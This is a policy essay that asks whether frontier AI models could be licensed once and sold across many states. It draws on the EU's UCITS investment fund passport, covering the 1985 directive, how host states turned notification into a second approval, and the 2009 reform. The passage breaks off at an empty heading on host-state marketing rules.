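# A single-market passport for frontier AI systems and the lessons of the UCITS fund rules

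## What a market passport is and what it would mean for frontier AI

A market passport is the right to sell a product in every participating state with a single authorisation. The European Union has had one for investment funds since 1985. A fund that meets the EU's common rules is called a UCITS (undertaking for collective investment in transferable securities). Once one member state has authorised the fund, its managers may offer it to the public in all the others. The state that authorises and supervises a product is its home state, and any other state where it is sold is a host state.

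Frontier AI systems, meaning products built on general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have no passport of this kind. Developers often release them in many countries at once, but the laws that apply differ by country. With a passport, one state would examine a model and the rest would accept the result.

### Three routes to market

*The Magnificent Seven* (Foster, 2024), a study of cross-border financial services, starts from the default that a firm licensed at home must also meet the requirements of any other country where it wants to do business, unless that country grants relief. The firm may end up proving much the same thing to several regulators.

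The EU's single market for medicines uses both the default, authorisation country by country, and alternatives to it. For most generic drugs and most drugs sold without a prescription, the company applies to a national regulator, which assesses the product for its own country, according to the European Medicines Agency's guide *Authorisation of medicines*. A company that wants to sell in several countries can get an authorisation in one member state and have others recognise it. If the drug has no authorisation anywhere in the EU, the company can apply in several states at once, and one of them acts as the "Reference Member State", the term used in the European Commission's *Authorisation procedures*.

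For most innovative medicines, the company instead sends a single application to a central agency, whose scientific committee weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the binding decision within 67 days of receiving the recommendation; the agency cannot authorise a medicine itself. An authorisation is valid in every member state and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

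EMA points out that companies must supply the same evidence on every route, so the choice of route determines who decides and where the decision applies. Even after a central authorisation, national and regional authorities set a medicine's price and decide whether the health system will pay for it, and EMA has no part in either decision. A medicine can therefore be legal to sell in a country where few patients can get it.

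The fund passport is a strong form of recognition because the home state's authorisation is by law valid in all member states from the start. No central body examines the fund.

### Recognition, harmonisation and the form of the law

Mutual recognition means that one state accepts another state's approval or test results in place of its own. Foster finds that most techniques for relieving foreign firms of a host state's rules depend on the host trusting the home regulator to do its job.

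States can recognise each other's products without first agreeing on common rules. The EU does this for ordinary goods that its own legislation does not cover, or covers only in part. The European Commission says that "any good lawfully sold in one EU country can be sold in another", even if it does not meet all of the second country's technical rules. A national authority can still keep a product off its market, but according to the summary *Mutual recognition of goods* on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, it must name the public interest at stake, provide scientific evidence and show that its decision is proportionate. The product normally stays on sale during the assessment. The authority may suspend sales at once if the product poses a serious risk to health, safety or the environment, or if the country generally prohibits such goods on grounds of public morality or public security.

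For investment funds, the EU chose to write common rules first, which lawyers call harmonisation. States that have agreed on what a fund must look like have less reason to inspect each other's funds. According to its preamble, the UCITS Directive aims at the "essential harmonisation necessary and sufficient to secure the mutual recognition of authorisation". That recognition leads to a single authorisation and supervision by the fund's home state.

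How far a state can add its own requirements depends on the kind of harmonisation. EUR-Lex's *European Union directives* distinguishes two kinds. Minimum harmonisation sets a floor that each state may exceed, often because some countries already had higher standards and wanted to keep them. Maximum harmonisation also sets a ceiling. Suppose a group of states agreed to test AI models for the ability to help design biological weapons. One of them could also require a test for persuasive disinformation under minimum harmonisation, but not under maximum harmonisation, at least within the field the common rules cover.

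Gold-plating means adding national requirements that exceed the common rules. It does a passport little harm when a state applies the extra requirements only to its own producers, because the burden falls on domestic firms. An add-on rule, which a host state applies to a product already authorised elsewhere, is more harmful.

It also matters whether the common EU law is a regulation or a directive. A regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result that the states must achieve, and each state then writes it into national law, generally within two years, as the European Commission's *Types of EU law* explains. The European Union's *Types of legislation* gives the example of the regulation that lets travellers use their phones in other EU countries without roaming charges. Employees' rights to minimum rest periods and a limit on weekly hours come from a directive,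 but the provisions that employers must follow are in national law.

A directive can set either minimum or maximum harmonisation. But it reaches firms as 27 national texts, and these can differ in their drafting even where every parliament meant to enact the same rules. Foster notes that EU financial law has moved from minimum to maximum harmonisation, and more recently from directives to regulations. The core UCITS rules are still in a directive.

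### What a UCITS fund is

A UCITS collects money from the public and spreads the risk by investing it in many shares, bonds and other assets that are easy to sell. Under the directive's definition, on EUR-Lex, investors can also hand back their units on request and receive their value out of the fund's assets, which makes the fund "open-ended". A management company runs the fund and picks the investments. A separate institution, the depositary, holds the assets so that the people who choose the investments do not also have custody of them. UCITS make up around 75% of all collective investments by small investors in Europe, according to the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*. EFAMA, the industry's trade association, put their net assets at about €18.3 trillion at the end of May 2026 in its *Investment Fund Industry Fact Sheet May 2026 Data* (2026).

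To authorise such a fund, an authority mainly approves its written rules, the company that will manage it and the choice of depositary. It is much less settled what an authority would approve for an AI model.

### What it would mean to authorise a frontier model

In 2023 and 2024 a number of researchers, executives and legislators, most of them American, proposed that developers of the most capable models should need a government's permission before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by people from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gave an early account of how this might work. It also describes two milder options. Companies could certify themselves against voluntary standards, or the law could impose safety duties and give an authority the power to punish breaches after they occur. Under a licensing system, a developer may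 not widely deploy a new frontier model until it has shown that it meets specified safety standards, and it keeps the licence only as long as it continues to meet them. The paper compares this to the rules for drugs, which no company can sell before proper testing.

The proposed standards begin with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. One set looks for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Another tests controllability, the extent to which the model reliably does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts check the developer's work. The assessed risk then determines the terms of release, which could range from no restrictions, through release with safeguards (such as extra training to make the model refuse risky instructions), to no release. If new information about the model's capabilities emerges later, the developer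 repeats the assessment and updates the safeguards. An authorisation of this kind would carry conditions, and the model would need continuing supervision, much as a fund does.

Anderljung and colleagues also considered a licence to develop a model. A check at release may come too late, because thieves can steal a model before then and developers use models internally well before they sell them. A development licence could require security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run.

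*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for "approval regulation", turned the idea into a procedure. Its steps come from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies each new type of aircraft before anyone may produce and sell it. A developer planning to train a model with computing power above some large threshold would first need a training authorisation, covering the model's details, the expected growth in its capabilities and the security measures around it. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet before lawful deployment, and the developer would plan a set of experiments for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating the conditions under which the developer may lawfully deploy it and the safety measures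 that must continue afterwards.

The deployment card is the closest thing in these proposals to a document that a second country could recognise, though neither proposal was designed for that purpose. Both focus mainly on the United States, with a single regulator and a single market.

The idea had prominent support at the time. *Certified Safe* lists among its public backers Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. It also cites a legislative framework by the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The proposals were more cautious than this support might suggest. Anderljung and colleagues argued that only the highest-risk AI activities justify a licence, and that requiring one for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They worried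 that premature rules would become fixed while the technology was still poorly understood, and that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead. They also said that a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist. According to *Certified Safe*, the main obstacles include writing a list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready and finding experiments that reliably show each requirement has been met.

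That last difficulty is more serious across borders. A national regulator that doubts a test can ask for another one, but under a passport, a host state has to accept the result and answer to its own public if the test missed something.

The alternative is to impose duties on developers without requiring approval before release. The developer must test its model, report on it and reduce the risks, and an authority can fine it or order changes. The EU's AI Act broadly takes this approach to the most capable general-purpose models. A host country would then have no authorisation to accept, but it could still accept the home authority's supervision or test results in place of its own, which would give the developer much of what a passport gives. The host would have less to justify that acceptance, however, because nobody would have certified in advance that the model was fit for release.

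### The model and the products built on it

A fund passport covers what the investor buys. With AI, a regulator may examine something several steps removed from what people use. The model is the trained system itself, in practice a very large file of numbers (its "weights") that determine its behaviour. Companies use it to make products such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a program that drafts letters for a hospital. Anderljung and colleagues describe how developers offer models through chatbots, through interfaces that let other firms build on them, or by publishing them openly, so a single model can be used in many applications, some of them in safety-critical sectors.

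Approval of the model could establish that it gives no serious help to someone making a weapon, but it would establish very little about whether a particular chatbot handles personal data lawfully or whether the hospital's software works well. A host state could accept the model's authorisation in full and still regulate the product, much as it accepts a medicine's authorisation and still decides what to pay for it. The value of a model passport to a developer therefore depends on who draws the line between model and product, and where.

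Models can also cross borders without being sold. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against the terms of the release. A passport governs lawful supply by a company that regulators can find, but copies in circulation are a problem for home and host states whether or not they recognise each other's approvals.

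### The question in two parts

A single approval could let a frontier model into many markets only if the states had a common standard for approving models and were prepared to accept the judgement of the model's home authority.

Almost any passport leaves host states some powers. A host state might examine the model again, charge an entry fee, add its own requirements, regulate the products, or suspend sales in an emergency. Several of these powers could coexist with a single approval. A power undoes the passport when its use forces the developer to satisfy each state in turn, as it would have to without a passport.

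## The 1985 UCITS Directive and its division of powers

The fund passport rests on a fairly short law, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/611/EEC* (1985). Ministers of the member states adopted it on 20 December 1985, more than nine years after the European Commission's first draft, and gave most states until 1 October 1989 to put it into national law. About ten of its 59 articles set out which powers each state has over a fund.

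In *Towards a European Market for the Undertakings for Collective Investment*, Vandamme (1988) explained the drafters' reasons for each of those articles. He had headed the Commission's securities division from 1973 until he retired in 1986 and had followed the negotiations from start to finish, but the views in the commentary are his own. He recalls that most governments held that they could not open their markets to foreign funds until the main national rules were substantially alike.

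### The home state's authorisation

Each fund has one home state, where Article 3 requires it to have both its registered office and its head office. Vandamme attributes this rule partly to fear of "letter-box" funds, with an address in the Community and all their management outside it. Under Article 4, the fund cannot operate until the home state's authority has authorised it, and that authorisation is "valid for all Member States". The authority must refuse if the directors of the management company or the depositary lack experience or a good reputation. It must also approve any later replacement of the manager or the depositary, and any change to the fund's rules, before it is made.

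Authorisation guarantees less than an investor might suppose. On Vandamme's reading, the authority must refuse a fund if its directors are not reputable, for instance because one of them has a fraud conviction, but it does not have to establish that they are. The Commission wanted authorities to inspect each prospectus before publication. Several governments objected that this would look like an endorsement and could make the authority liable, so Article 32 only requires the fund to send its prospectus to the authority. A host state that accepted a foreign authorisation was relying on a check of the fund's structure and paperwork, and each home state decided how thorough that check would be.

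### Stricter rules, but only at home

The UCITS directive lets a fund's home state add requirements to protect investors. Under Article 1(7), a state may impose stricter or additional requirements on funds situated in its territory, provided they apply generally and do not conflict with the directive. In one of Vandamme's examples, the state could cap a type of holding at 3% of a fund's assets where the directive allows 5%. It could also demand quarterly reports on top of the half-yearly and annual ones.

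Host states have no such option. Under Article 1(6), when a fund from another member state sells its units, the host may not apply "any other provisions whatsoever in the field covered by this Directive", except for the articles on marketing and the rules on capital movements. The directive is therefore a floor for the home state and a ceiling for host states. A host also cannot enforce the common rules against a foreign fund, because Articles 49 and 52 leave that to the home authority.

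Vandamme saw that this would put funds from stricter states at a competitive disadvantage. If state B holds its own funds to a 3% limit, a fund from state A can still sell in B with a 5% limit, and B can only decide whether to keep the stricter limit for its own funds. He expected little harm, since he thought the directive already contained all the important obligations. The arrangement also gives every state a reason not to add stricter rules of its own.

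One kind of stricter rule did reach foreign funds, though indirectly. Article 25 forbids a fund manager to buy enough voting shares to gain "significant influence" over a company. Some states had already set a numerical limit for this, generally 5% of the voting shares, and they worried that foreign funds could buy larger stakes in their companies than domestic funds could. The Council recommended that, if the other state asks, the home authority should make its funds respect that state's limit when they buy shares in companies there. The host state still gained no power over the fund itself.

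### What the host state kept

Section VIII of the directive, Articles 44 to 48, sets out the host's powers. Under Article 44, a foreign fund must obey the host's laws on matters the directive does not govern. The fund has a right to advertise, subject to local advertising law, and the host must apply all these rules without discrimination. A host that bans direct selling for its own funds may therefore ban it for foreign ones too, even if their home state permits it. Vandamme reads the non-discrimination clause as covering the effects of the rules as well as their wording, so a host may not apply them in a way that makes selling impracticable for foreign funds but not for domestic ones.

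Article 45 requires the fund to arrange local facilities so that investors in the host state can receive payments, redeem their units and obtain the fund's documents. A bank already established there can provide these facilities. Vandamme thinks the host state may not require a legal representative, because that would make the right to sell depend on having an establishment in the country. Article 47 requires the fund to distribute the same documents as at home, in at least one of the host state's official languages.

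Before it sells anything, the fund must go through the notification procedure in Article 46. It informs both authorities and sends the host a set of papers:

- the home authority's attestation that the fund meets the directive's conditions
- the fund's rules, prospectus and latest reports
- details of how it will market its units in the host state.

The fund may start selling two months later, unless the host state has by then issued a reasoned decision that the marketing arrangements break the rules in Article 44(1) or Article 45. The host state cannot refuse because of the manager's quality or the fund's investment policy. Vandamme insisted that such a decision could not "under any circumstances" become a second authorisation. Regulators tested that proposition over the next two decades.

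Article 52 divides the power to punish in the same way. Only the home authority may act against a fund that breaks the law or its own rules, except that the host may act on breaches of Section VIII.

### An undefined boundary

All of this depends on where the directive's "field" ends, which the directive does not define. The Commission's original draft had let the host state keep its "marketing rules", meaning roughly those on trade registration, promotion, unfair competition and direct selling. Even this was contentious. A committee of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1977), noted that the European Parliament had welcomed the draft but called it incomplete, partly because each state would keep its own marketing arrangements.

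The negotiators later dropped the term "marketing rules" because they also meant to cover some rules that few people would describe as marketing. They replaced it with laws "which do not fall within the field governed by this Directive". Vandamme admits that the new wording is "not entirely clear" and lists what the field includes: authorisation, structure, management (including investment and borrowing), published information and supervision. In his view, it also includes every other national rule aimed specifically at funds, except rules on how they promote their units.

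On this reading, the field covered by the directive includes matters on which it has no rules, such as the legal form of a management company or conflicts of interest in managing a fund. Only the home state may fill such gaps, so a host state with detailed rules on both may not apply them to a foreign fund. A common AI testing law drafted this way would stop a host state from adding its own test even where that law had none.

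Vandamme's borderline cases show how hard it was to separate home and host powers. In one, the host state requires funds to publish their periodic reports in newspapers and the home state does not. Article 47 refers to the home state's publication procedures, while Article 45 requires the fund to make information available in accordance with the host's law. Vandamme sides with the host because he reads Article 47 as covering the content of the documents, not the method of publication. A few pages earlier, however, he wrote that the procedures must be the same as at home. He also says that a host may not demand changes to the documents to suit local circumstances, but then allows that a duty to adapt them might be seen as implicit in the directive's purpose.

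He expected cooperation between authorities to settle such disputes. The directive set up a Contact Committee of national and Commission representatives, but Article 53 kept it out of individual cases. A fund could challenge a host's decision in court under Article 51, but a manager waiting to launch had an obvious reason to comply instead. The boundary was still causing problems two decades later, when the European Commission's *Respective powers retained by the Home Member State* (2007) offered an official interpretation of Section VIII.

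### One fund, from Luxembourg to London

A fund with its offices in Luxembourg that invested in listed European shares and wanted to attract British savers needed authorisation only from the Luxembourg authority. The United Kingdom, then a member state, could not require a second authorisation. Luxembourg could also use options in the directive that the UK had declined, such as a higher limit on holdings in one company, and the UK had to accept funds authorised on those terms.

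The savers' money must then be able to leave the country. Article 1(6) left capital controls in place, and these alone could have defeated the passport. The Oireachtas committee recorded that an Irish investor buying foreign securities in 1977 paid a premium of about 30% over the official exchange rate. On the same day as the first directive, ministers adopted a second that removed the remaining exchange restrictions on UCITS units by October 1989 (1991 for Portugal). After that date the UK cannot use exchange restrictions to stop the fund.

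The host state can first act when it receives the notification. *Regulation of Investment Business*, a part of the UK's Financial Services Act 1986, sets out the British procedure. The fund's operator writes to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, at least two months before inviting anyone in the UK to invest. The operator describes how it will make the invitation and encloses the certificate from Luxembourg. The minister may block the fund within two months by giving notice that the manner of the invitation breaks UK law. The notice must give reasons, and the operator has 21 days to reply.

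So far the Act follows Article 46 closely. But it also requires a UK address for serving legal documents, and it lets the government set further requirements for recognition and ask for more documents with the notice. A host state could require more paperwork without changing the grounds for refusal.

Once sales begin, the UK may regulate how the fund finds and treats its British customers. The Act exempts the operator of a recognised fund from most of its conduct rules, but not from those on procuring investors and advising them. The fund must also keep its local facilities running and supply its documents in English. Vandamme thinks the host country may order a fund that breaks the marketing rules to suspend sales.

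Suppose the manager deliberately puts 12% of the fund into one company's shares, more than the directive ever allows. British investors bear the same risk as Luxembourg investors, but the UK authority may not intervene in the portfolio. It can tell the Luxembourg authority what it knows, since Article 50 obliges the two to cooperate, but it must then wait for Luxembourg to act. The directive gives the UK no power to withdraw the fund's authorisation or stop investors from redeeming their units. If Luxembourg takes either measure, it must inform the UK without delay.

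### The short list of permitted investments

Investment limits, as well as marketing rules, made the passport disappointing at first. A fund could use it only if its portfolio complied with Articles 19 to 26, which were in effect written for funds of listed shares and bonds. At least 90% of the investments had to be securities listed on a stock exchange or traded on another regulated market, or new issues that soon would be. Funds could not hold precious metals. Managers could use options and similar instruments for "efficient portfolio management" or to protect against currency movements, but not as investments in their own right.

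The directive also required funds to diversify. A fund could put no more than 5% of its assets into securities from one issuer, so a fully invested fund needed at least 20 issuers. Its home state could raise the limit to 10%, as long as the holdings above 5% did not add up to more than 40% of the fund. This lowered the minimum to 16 issuers, with four holdings of 10% and twelve of 5%. The limits were looser for government bonds. With its authority's consent, a fund could invest entirely in government bonds, provided it held at least six different issues and none made up more than 30% of its assets.

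The list was narrow because several governments, according to Vandamme, would admit foreign funds only if these invested exclusively in transferable securities. They also worried that a fund might gain entry on those terms and then switch to gold or property. Some experts suggested letting a fund convert if it first offered to buy back its units. The governments concerned replied that investors might be attracted by gold and keep their units. Article 1(5) therefore forbids conversion outright, which Vandamme describes as a condition of access to the whole Community. A fund that wants to change has to wind itself up and start again.

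The Directive made occasional exceptions for individual countries. Many Danish funds invested mainly in *pantebreve*, local mortgage instruments not traded on a stock exchange. Article 54 treats these as regulated-market securities "solely for the purpose of Danish UCITS". A French or German fund could hold them only if its state recognised them, and then only within the 10% allowance for other assets.

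The list did not keep up with the market. By the time of the European Commission's *Proposal for a European Parliament and Council Directive amending Directive 85/611/EEC* (1998), it excluded funds that specialised in bank deposits and funds that invested in other funds, since a UCITS could put only 5% of its assets into units of other open-ended funds. Funds that tracked a stock index ran into difficulty if one company made up more than 10% of the index. A fund outside the list had no passport, so a host state could refuse it or set conditions, subject to the treaty's general ban on discrimination. In an article on European Sources Online, Steffan Matthias, secretary-general of the European fund industry's federation, said that the European market was fragmenting because the rules did not cover the industry's latest products.

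States did not interpret the list uniformly either. The directive allowed "ancillary liquid assets" without defining them. Vandamme reported that the negotiators understood this to mean a fund could at times hold more than 25% of its assets in this form, as long as holding cash was not its objective. Ten years later, the European Commission said the term covered little more than the money needed to pay investors, plus the proceeds of sales awaiting reinvestment. In its opinion on the 1998 proposals, the European Central Bank also noted that member states appeared to have interpreted the directive differently.

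The early results were mixed. Ciani (1996), in *European Investment Funds*, counted 6,818 UCITS at the end of 1994, about 32% of them sold across borders. Some 2,200 funds were therefore using the passport five years after the main deadline, a respectable number for a new legal device. The other two thirds were sold only in their home countries, and the figure does not show how many of them had run into marketing rules abroad and how many had never tried to sell there.

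### The failure of UCITS II

The Commission proposed to widen the list in February 1993, in a draft that became known as UCITS II. The Commission's *Amended proposal for a European Parliament and Council Directive* of July 1994 named the funds concerned: money market funds, cash funds, funds of UCITS and master-feeder funds (in which one fund channels its investors' money into another).

The European Parliament had backed the proposal in 1993, but in March 1995 the Council told the Commission and the Parliament that it could not reach a common position, according to Parltrack's legislative record, *Undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities UCITS*. The Council asked for a closer look at certain technical points and for a more consistent text. The procedure formally ended in December 1998.

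By then the Commission had started again with two proposals, one on what funds may hold and one on management companies and prospectuses, so that disagreement over one would not delay the other. It also wanted to clear up ambiguities in the 1985 text, which it and the member states considered a precondition for widening the list of permitted assets. Both proposals passed in December 2001, sixteen years after the original directive. Master-feeder funds were not allowed until the 2009 reform.

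## How notification became a second approval, 1989 to 2011

The 1985 directive allowed a host regulator to object only to a foreign fund's marketing plans, and gave it two months to do so. National practice departed widely from this rule. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2006) reported that notification had in many cases "turned into a kind of additional authorisation", the outcome Vandamme had ruled out.

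### From waiting period to review

The procedure gave host regulators leverage beyond their legal powers. The fund sent its papers straight to the host authority and then had to wait. The authority could judge only the marketing plan, but the file also contained the prospectus and the fund's rules. In practice an official could ask about any of these documents without giving the reasons that the directive required for a refusal.

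Host authorities also had considerable control over how long notification took. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment of the Legislative Proposal Amending the UCITS Directive* (2008), regulators routinely paused the two-month limit while they waited for clarifications or further documents. People interviewed for the 2006 assessment complained that in some states two months had become the minimum time a regulator took to respond with a request for more information.

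According to the 2008 assessment, some host regulators asked for documents that the directive did not mention or for extra translations, and others asked for changes to the prospectus. In a few reported cases, regulators checked or questioned the home state's authorisation itself, which the directive gave them no power to do.

Most of the details come from a 2005 report by EFAMA and its British counterpart, the Investment Management Association, on which the Commission relied. Seven countries, including France, Luxembourg and Sweden, required a special addendum. The paperwork for a new sub-fund (a separate portfolio within a larger "umbrella" fund) also differed by country. France required two directors to certify that the prospectus was accurate. Spain required a director's letter confirming that the documents met the Spanish regulator's requirements, and Germany required letters from the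 fund's local agents and proof that the fund had paid the fee. The two associations found that only the UK added nothing to the directive's list, although its 1986 Act had allowed the government to ask for more.

The European Commission accepted that some of the host states' demands might be lawful because they followed from national marketing rules, which the directive left to the host state. It also blamed the directive for not making clear which documents a fund had to translate or when. It noticed "certain distrust among national regulators", perhaps made worse by funds that some authorities found hard to understand. The Commission argued that if a home state was authorising funds that broke the rules, the remedy was legal action against that state, not a second check by every host state. This was legally sound, but it did little to reassure a regulator whose country's savers were about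 to buy the fund.

The 2001 reform had already tried clearer drafting, without success. It created a "simplified prospectus", a shorter document for ordinary investors, and barred member states from requiring any change to it except translation. Some host regulators asked for changes anyway. Managers in a hurry had good reason to agree, because the fund still had to send its file to the host regulator and wait. An AI passport would create the same pressure if each host authority received a developer's test results before release and could ask questions while the developer waited.

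### Delays and costs

For the 2006 assessment, the consultancy CRA interviewed fund managers and regulators about how long approval took and what it cost. The table compares how long each country's regulator took to authorise a domestic fund with how long it took to process a foreign fund's notification. The last column gives the fee for notifying a single fund.

| Country | Authorisation of a domestic fund | Notification of a foreign fund | Notification fee |
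|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1–2 weeks | 2 months | Varies with assets and sales |
| France | 4 weeks on average | 8 weeks, occasionally up to 6 months | €1,000 a year |
| Germany | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | €1,500, then €500 a year |
| Ireland | 6–8 weeks on average | 2 weeks | None |
| Italy | 20 days for the prospectus, 40 for the fund rules | 2 months, but up to 16 weeks | €1,400 a year |
| Luxembourg | 2–8 weeks | 8 weeks | €2,650 a year |
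| Poland | 5–6 months | 2 months | €4,000 once |
| Spain | Typically 1 month, up to 2 | Typically 1 month, up to 2 | 0.014% of estimated sales, within limits |
| Sweden | 3 months, or 6 for a complex fund | Usually 2 months, sometimes 4 weeks | €540 a year |
| UK | 6 weeks | 2 months | €870, plus a variable annual fee |

In Belgium, France, Germany and the UK, regulators took longer to process a foreign fund that another state had already approved than to approve a new domestic one. Several countries charged the same fee for both, though the host regulator had much less to do for a foreign fund. Ireland processed foreign funds under the same directive in two weeks and charged no fee, so the directive did not require the delays elsewhere.

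These are typical times reported by people in the business, not figures from a count of actual files, so they do not show how often a French notification took six months. The European Commission's *White Paper on Enhancing the Single Market Framework for Investment Funds* (2006) mentions cases of eight to nine months but does not give the number of cases either. CRA also found that regulators were getting faster.

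The direct costs were small compared with the assets UCITS held, which were about €4.2 trillion at the end of 2004. EFAMA and its British counterpart estimated that the industry had spent more than €20 million on initial notifications and was spending about €25 million a year to keep them up to date. The European Commission put notification at less than 0.25 basis points (0.0025%) of total fund costs for the largest providers. Smaller firms felt the burden more, and some kept to the countries that were easiest to enter.

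Fund managers cared more about time. The first firm to bring out a new type of fund has an advantage with distributors and investors, and it can lose that advantage if it has to wait several months. Rival products such as structured notes and certificates came under a different EU law, the Prospectus Directive, whose notification procedure took three days. The European Commission's *Executive Summary to the Impact Assessment Report* (2008) therefore ranks these lost opportunities above the direct costs. CRA could not put a figure on the lost opportunities, and the Commission conceded in 2006 that the data were too poor to quantify the costs and benefits of any of the reforms it was considering. The most serious part of the complaint was thus based largely on claims by firms that wanted the procedure cut back.

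### A passport in heavy use

Managers still kept using the passport. The European Commission counted more than 29,000 notifications by March 2007. The number of funds was much lower, because a fund had to notify each host state in which it was sold. At the end of 2004, nearly 5,000 UCITS, or 17% of the total, were on sale in at least three member states, 50% more than three years earlier.

The White Paper put cross-border sales at about 66% of the industry's net inflows in 2005. The Commission reached this approximation by adding up net sales of funds based in Luxembourg (€236 billion) and Ireland (€45 billion), reasoning that almost all of these funds sell abroad. But the total includes "round-trip" funds, which a bank sets up in, for example, Luxembourg and then sells only to customers in its home country. Such a fund needs the passport and has to notify a host state, so it is evidence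 that the legal device worked, but it does little to give savers a choice of foreign managers.

Notification was only one reason most funds stayed in a single country. The European Commission also named investors' preferences, habit and differences in taxation. Banks and insurers mainly sold their own group's funds, and these in-house channels accounted for 81% of distribution in Europe in 2004. A faster procedure would not have made a bank sell its competitors' funds. The cross-border market grew quickly despite slow notification, but the figures cannot show how much larger it would have been without the delays.

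### The Commission's reading of the boundary

Two attempts to repair the procedure preceded new legislation. In June 2006 the Committee of European Securities Regulators, a network of the national authorities, adopted guidelines that recommended a standard notification letter and adherence to the two-month limit, counted from the date the file was complete. Regulators were also to publish an overview of their national rules online. The guidelines were not binding, and the directive still gave host authorities the file and two months to study it.

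The European Commission's interpretative communication followed in March 2007. It reserves to the home state much the same matters that Vandamme had listed: authorisation, structure, management and the information a fund must give its investors. A host state may not add rules or ask for further information on these matters. The host state regulates the distribution network that must be in place before sales begin, which may mean using an authorised local intermediary. It also regulates advertising, selling techniques such as cold calling, and local facilities for investors.

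A host state that thinks a fund with a guarantee, or one with unusually risky investments, needs an extra warning can require it from its own funds but cannot have it added to a foreign fund's prospectus. It can order changes to the foreign fund's advertising leaflet and check the translation of its prospectus. It cannot keep a foreign fund out because it considers the product unsuitable for ordinary investors, since that would reopen the home state's authorisation.

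The prospectus had to explain how investors would receive payments and redeem their units, and the host regulator could check that this information complied with local rules on facilities for investors. The host regulator therefore had a legitimate reason to examine a document that was otherwise the home state's responsibility.

Vandamme had tried to divide responsibility between home and host states with a general rule that left nearly every law aimed specifically at funds to the home state. The Commission conceded that "it is not possible to establish a definitive list" of the host's responsibilities, and relied instead on tests from the case law of the European Court of Justice. Under these tests, a host state that restricts a foreign fund to protect investors must show that the restriction is objectively necessary for that purpose and that less stringent rules would not achieve it.

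The communication was of little use to a manager launching a fund. It "does not create any right or obligation", and the Commission reserved the right to change its view, for instance after a court ruling. Whether a rule is necessary and proportionate depends on the facts, so somebody would have had to litigate the disputed requirements one by one while the fund stayed off the market. The communication also left the two-month wait unchanged. The Commission itself did not expect the communication to be enough, and had already announced in the White Paper four months earlier that it would propose amending the directive.

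### The 2009 repair

The most radical design the Commission considered would have authorised a fund's operator once and let it certify its own funds from then on. For AI, this would mean licensing the developer and trusting it to approve its own models. The Commission rejected the idea because official approval of each fund gave the UCITS name its value, including with regulators in Asia and Latin America.

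The 2008 assessment compared the two remaining options. The host authority could still check a fund's marketing arrangements in advance but finish within two weeks, or the fund could start selling at once and the host could check afterwards. The European Commission thought the first would change little, because regulators could still pause the two-week period and funds would still need local lawyers to deal with them. Some national authorities and consumer representatives objected that, under the second, a regulator might act only after investors had lost money. The Commission replied that the home authority had already examined the fund, that the threat of later penalties would deter misconduct, and that about 75% of fund sales went through banks and investment firms that EU law already regulated. It judged the remaining risk small and chose the second option.

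The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/65/EC* (2009), known as UCITS IV, which member states had to apply from July 2011. Article 93 turned the route of the file around. Suppose a Luxembourg fund wants to sell in France:

1. The fund sends a notification letter to the Luxembourg authority. The letter describes the marketing arrangements in France, and the fund encloses its rules, prospectus, latest reports and "key investor information", a short document that replaced the simplified prospectus.
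2. The Luxembourg authority checks that the file is complete. Within ten working days of receiving the complete file, it sends everything to the French authority, with an attestation that the fund meets the directive's conditions.
3. It immediately tells the fund that it has done so. The fund may sell in France from the date of that message.

The French authority has nothing to approve and may not request any other document for the notification. Regulators must accept the files electronically. Translation also became cheaper. France can require the key investor information in French or another language it approves, but the fund may leave the prospectus and reports in a language customary in international finance, in practice English.

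The directive left the host state's other powers largely unchanged. A foreign fund must still obey local marketing law, though Article 91 now requires each state to publish the relevant rules online clearly. Article 92 keeps the duty to provide local facilities. Article 94 lets the host decide how investors receive their documents, and Article 97 lets it supervise compliance with all these requirements. The European Commission had considered fully harmonising the marketing rules but decided against it. It reasoned that the differences often reflected national culture or ideas about investor protection, and that the effort might prove fruitless.

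Fees also remained. In 2006 the Commission had expected a true notification to cost much less than before, or nothing, but the articles on cross-border marketing set no limit on what a host state may charge.

### What the first evaluation found

HM Treasury reviewed the change five years later in its *Post implementation review of the undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities* (2016). It sent questions to the main trade associations and drew on information from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator. It concluded that the new procedure might have made selling funds abroad somewhat more efficient for British firms. Foreign funds had faced few barriers in the UK even before the change.

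The associations reported that the ten-day step could take up to six weeks in some member states. In 2008 the European Commission had doubted that the home authority needed a deadline, because a state that wants to attract funds has no reason to delay them. Even with a deadline, some of the delay had moved from the host authority to the home authority. The ten days start only when the file is complete, so part of the six weeks may have been spent on missing papers, and the review does not give the number of funds that waited that long. Six weeks is still far shorter than the eight or nine months of the worst earlier cases.

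The Treasury could not work out how much the reform had cost or saved the industry, because the associations had no records of their members' costs. The associations also complained about registration fees, compulsory local agents and national marketing rules, none of which the new procedure had removed.

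## Marketing rules, fees and local agents since 2011

Host states kept their add-on rules under the new notification procedure because the 2009 directive had left marketing, local facilities and fees to them. From July 2011 a Luxembourg fund could enter France without waiting for the French regulator, but it might still have to hire a French agent, pay the regulator an annual fee and submit some advertisements to the regulator before using them.

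The European Commission surveyed these rules in a 2018 impact assessment, drawing on consultations with fund managers and regulators. In 2021 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national securities regulators and supervises some firms directly, asked the national authorities to summarise their rules and published the answers in *Marketing requirements and marketing communications under the Regulation on cross-border distribution*.

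### What a host state could still demand

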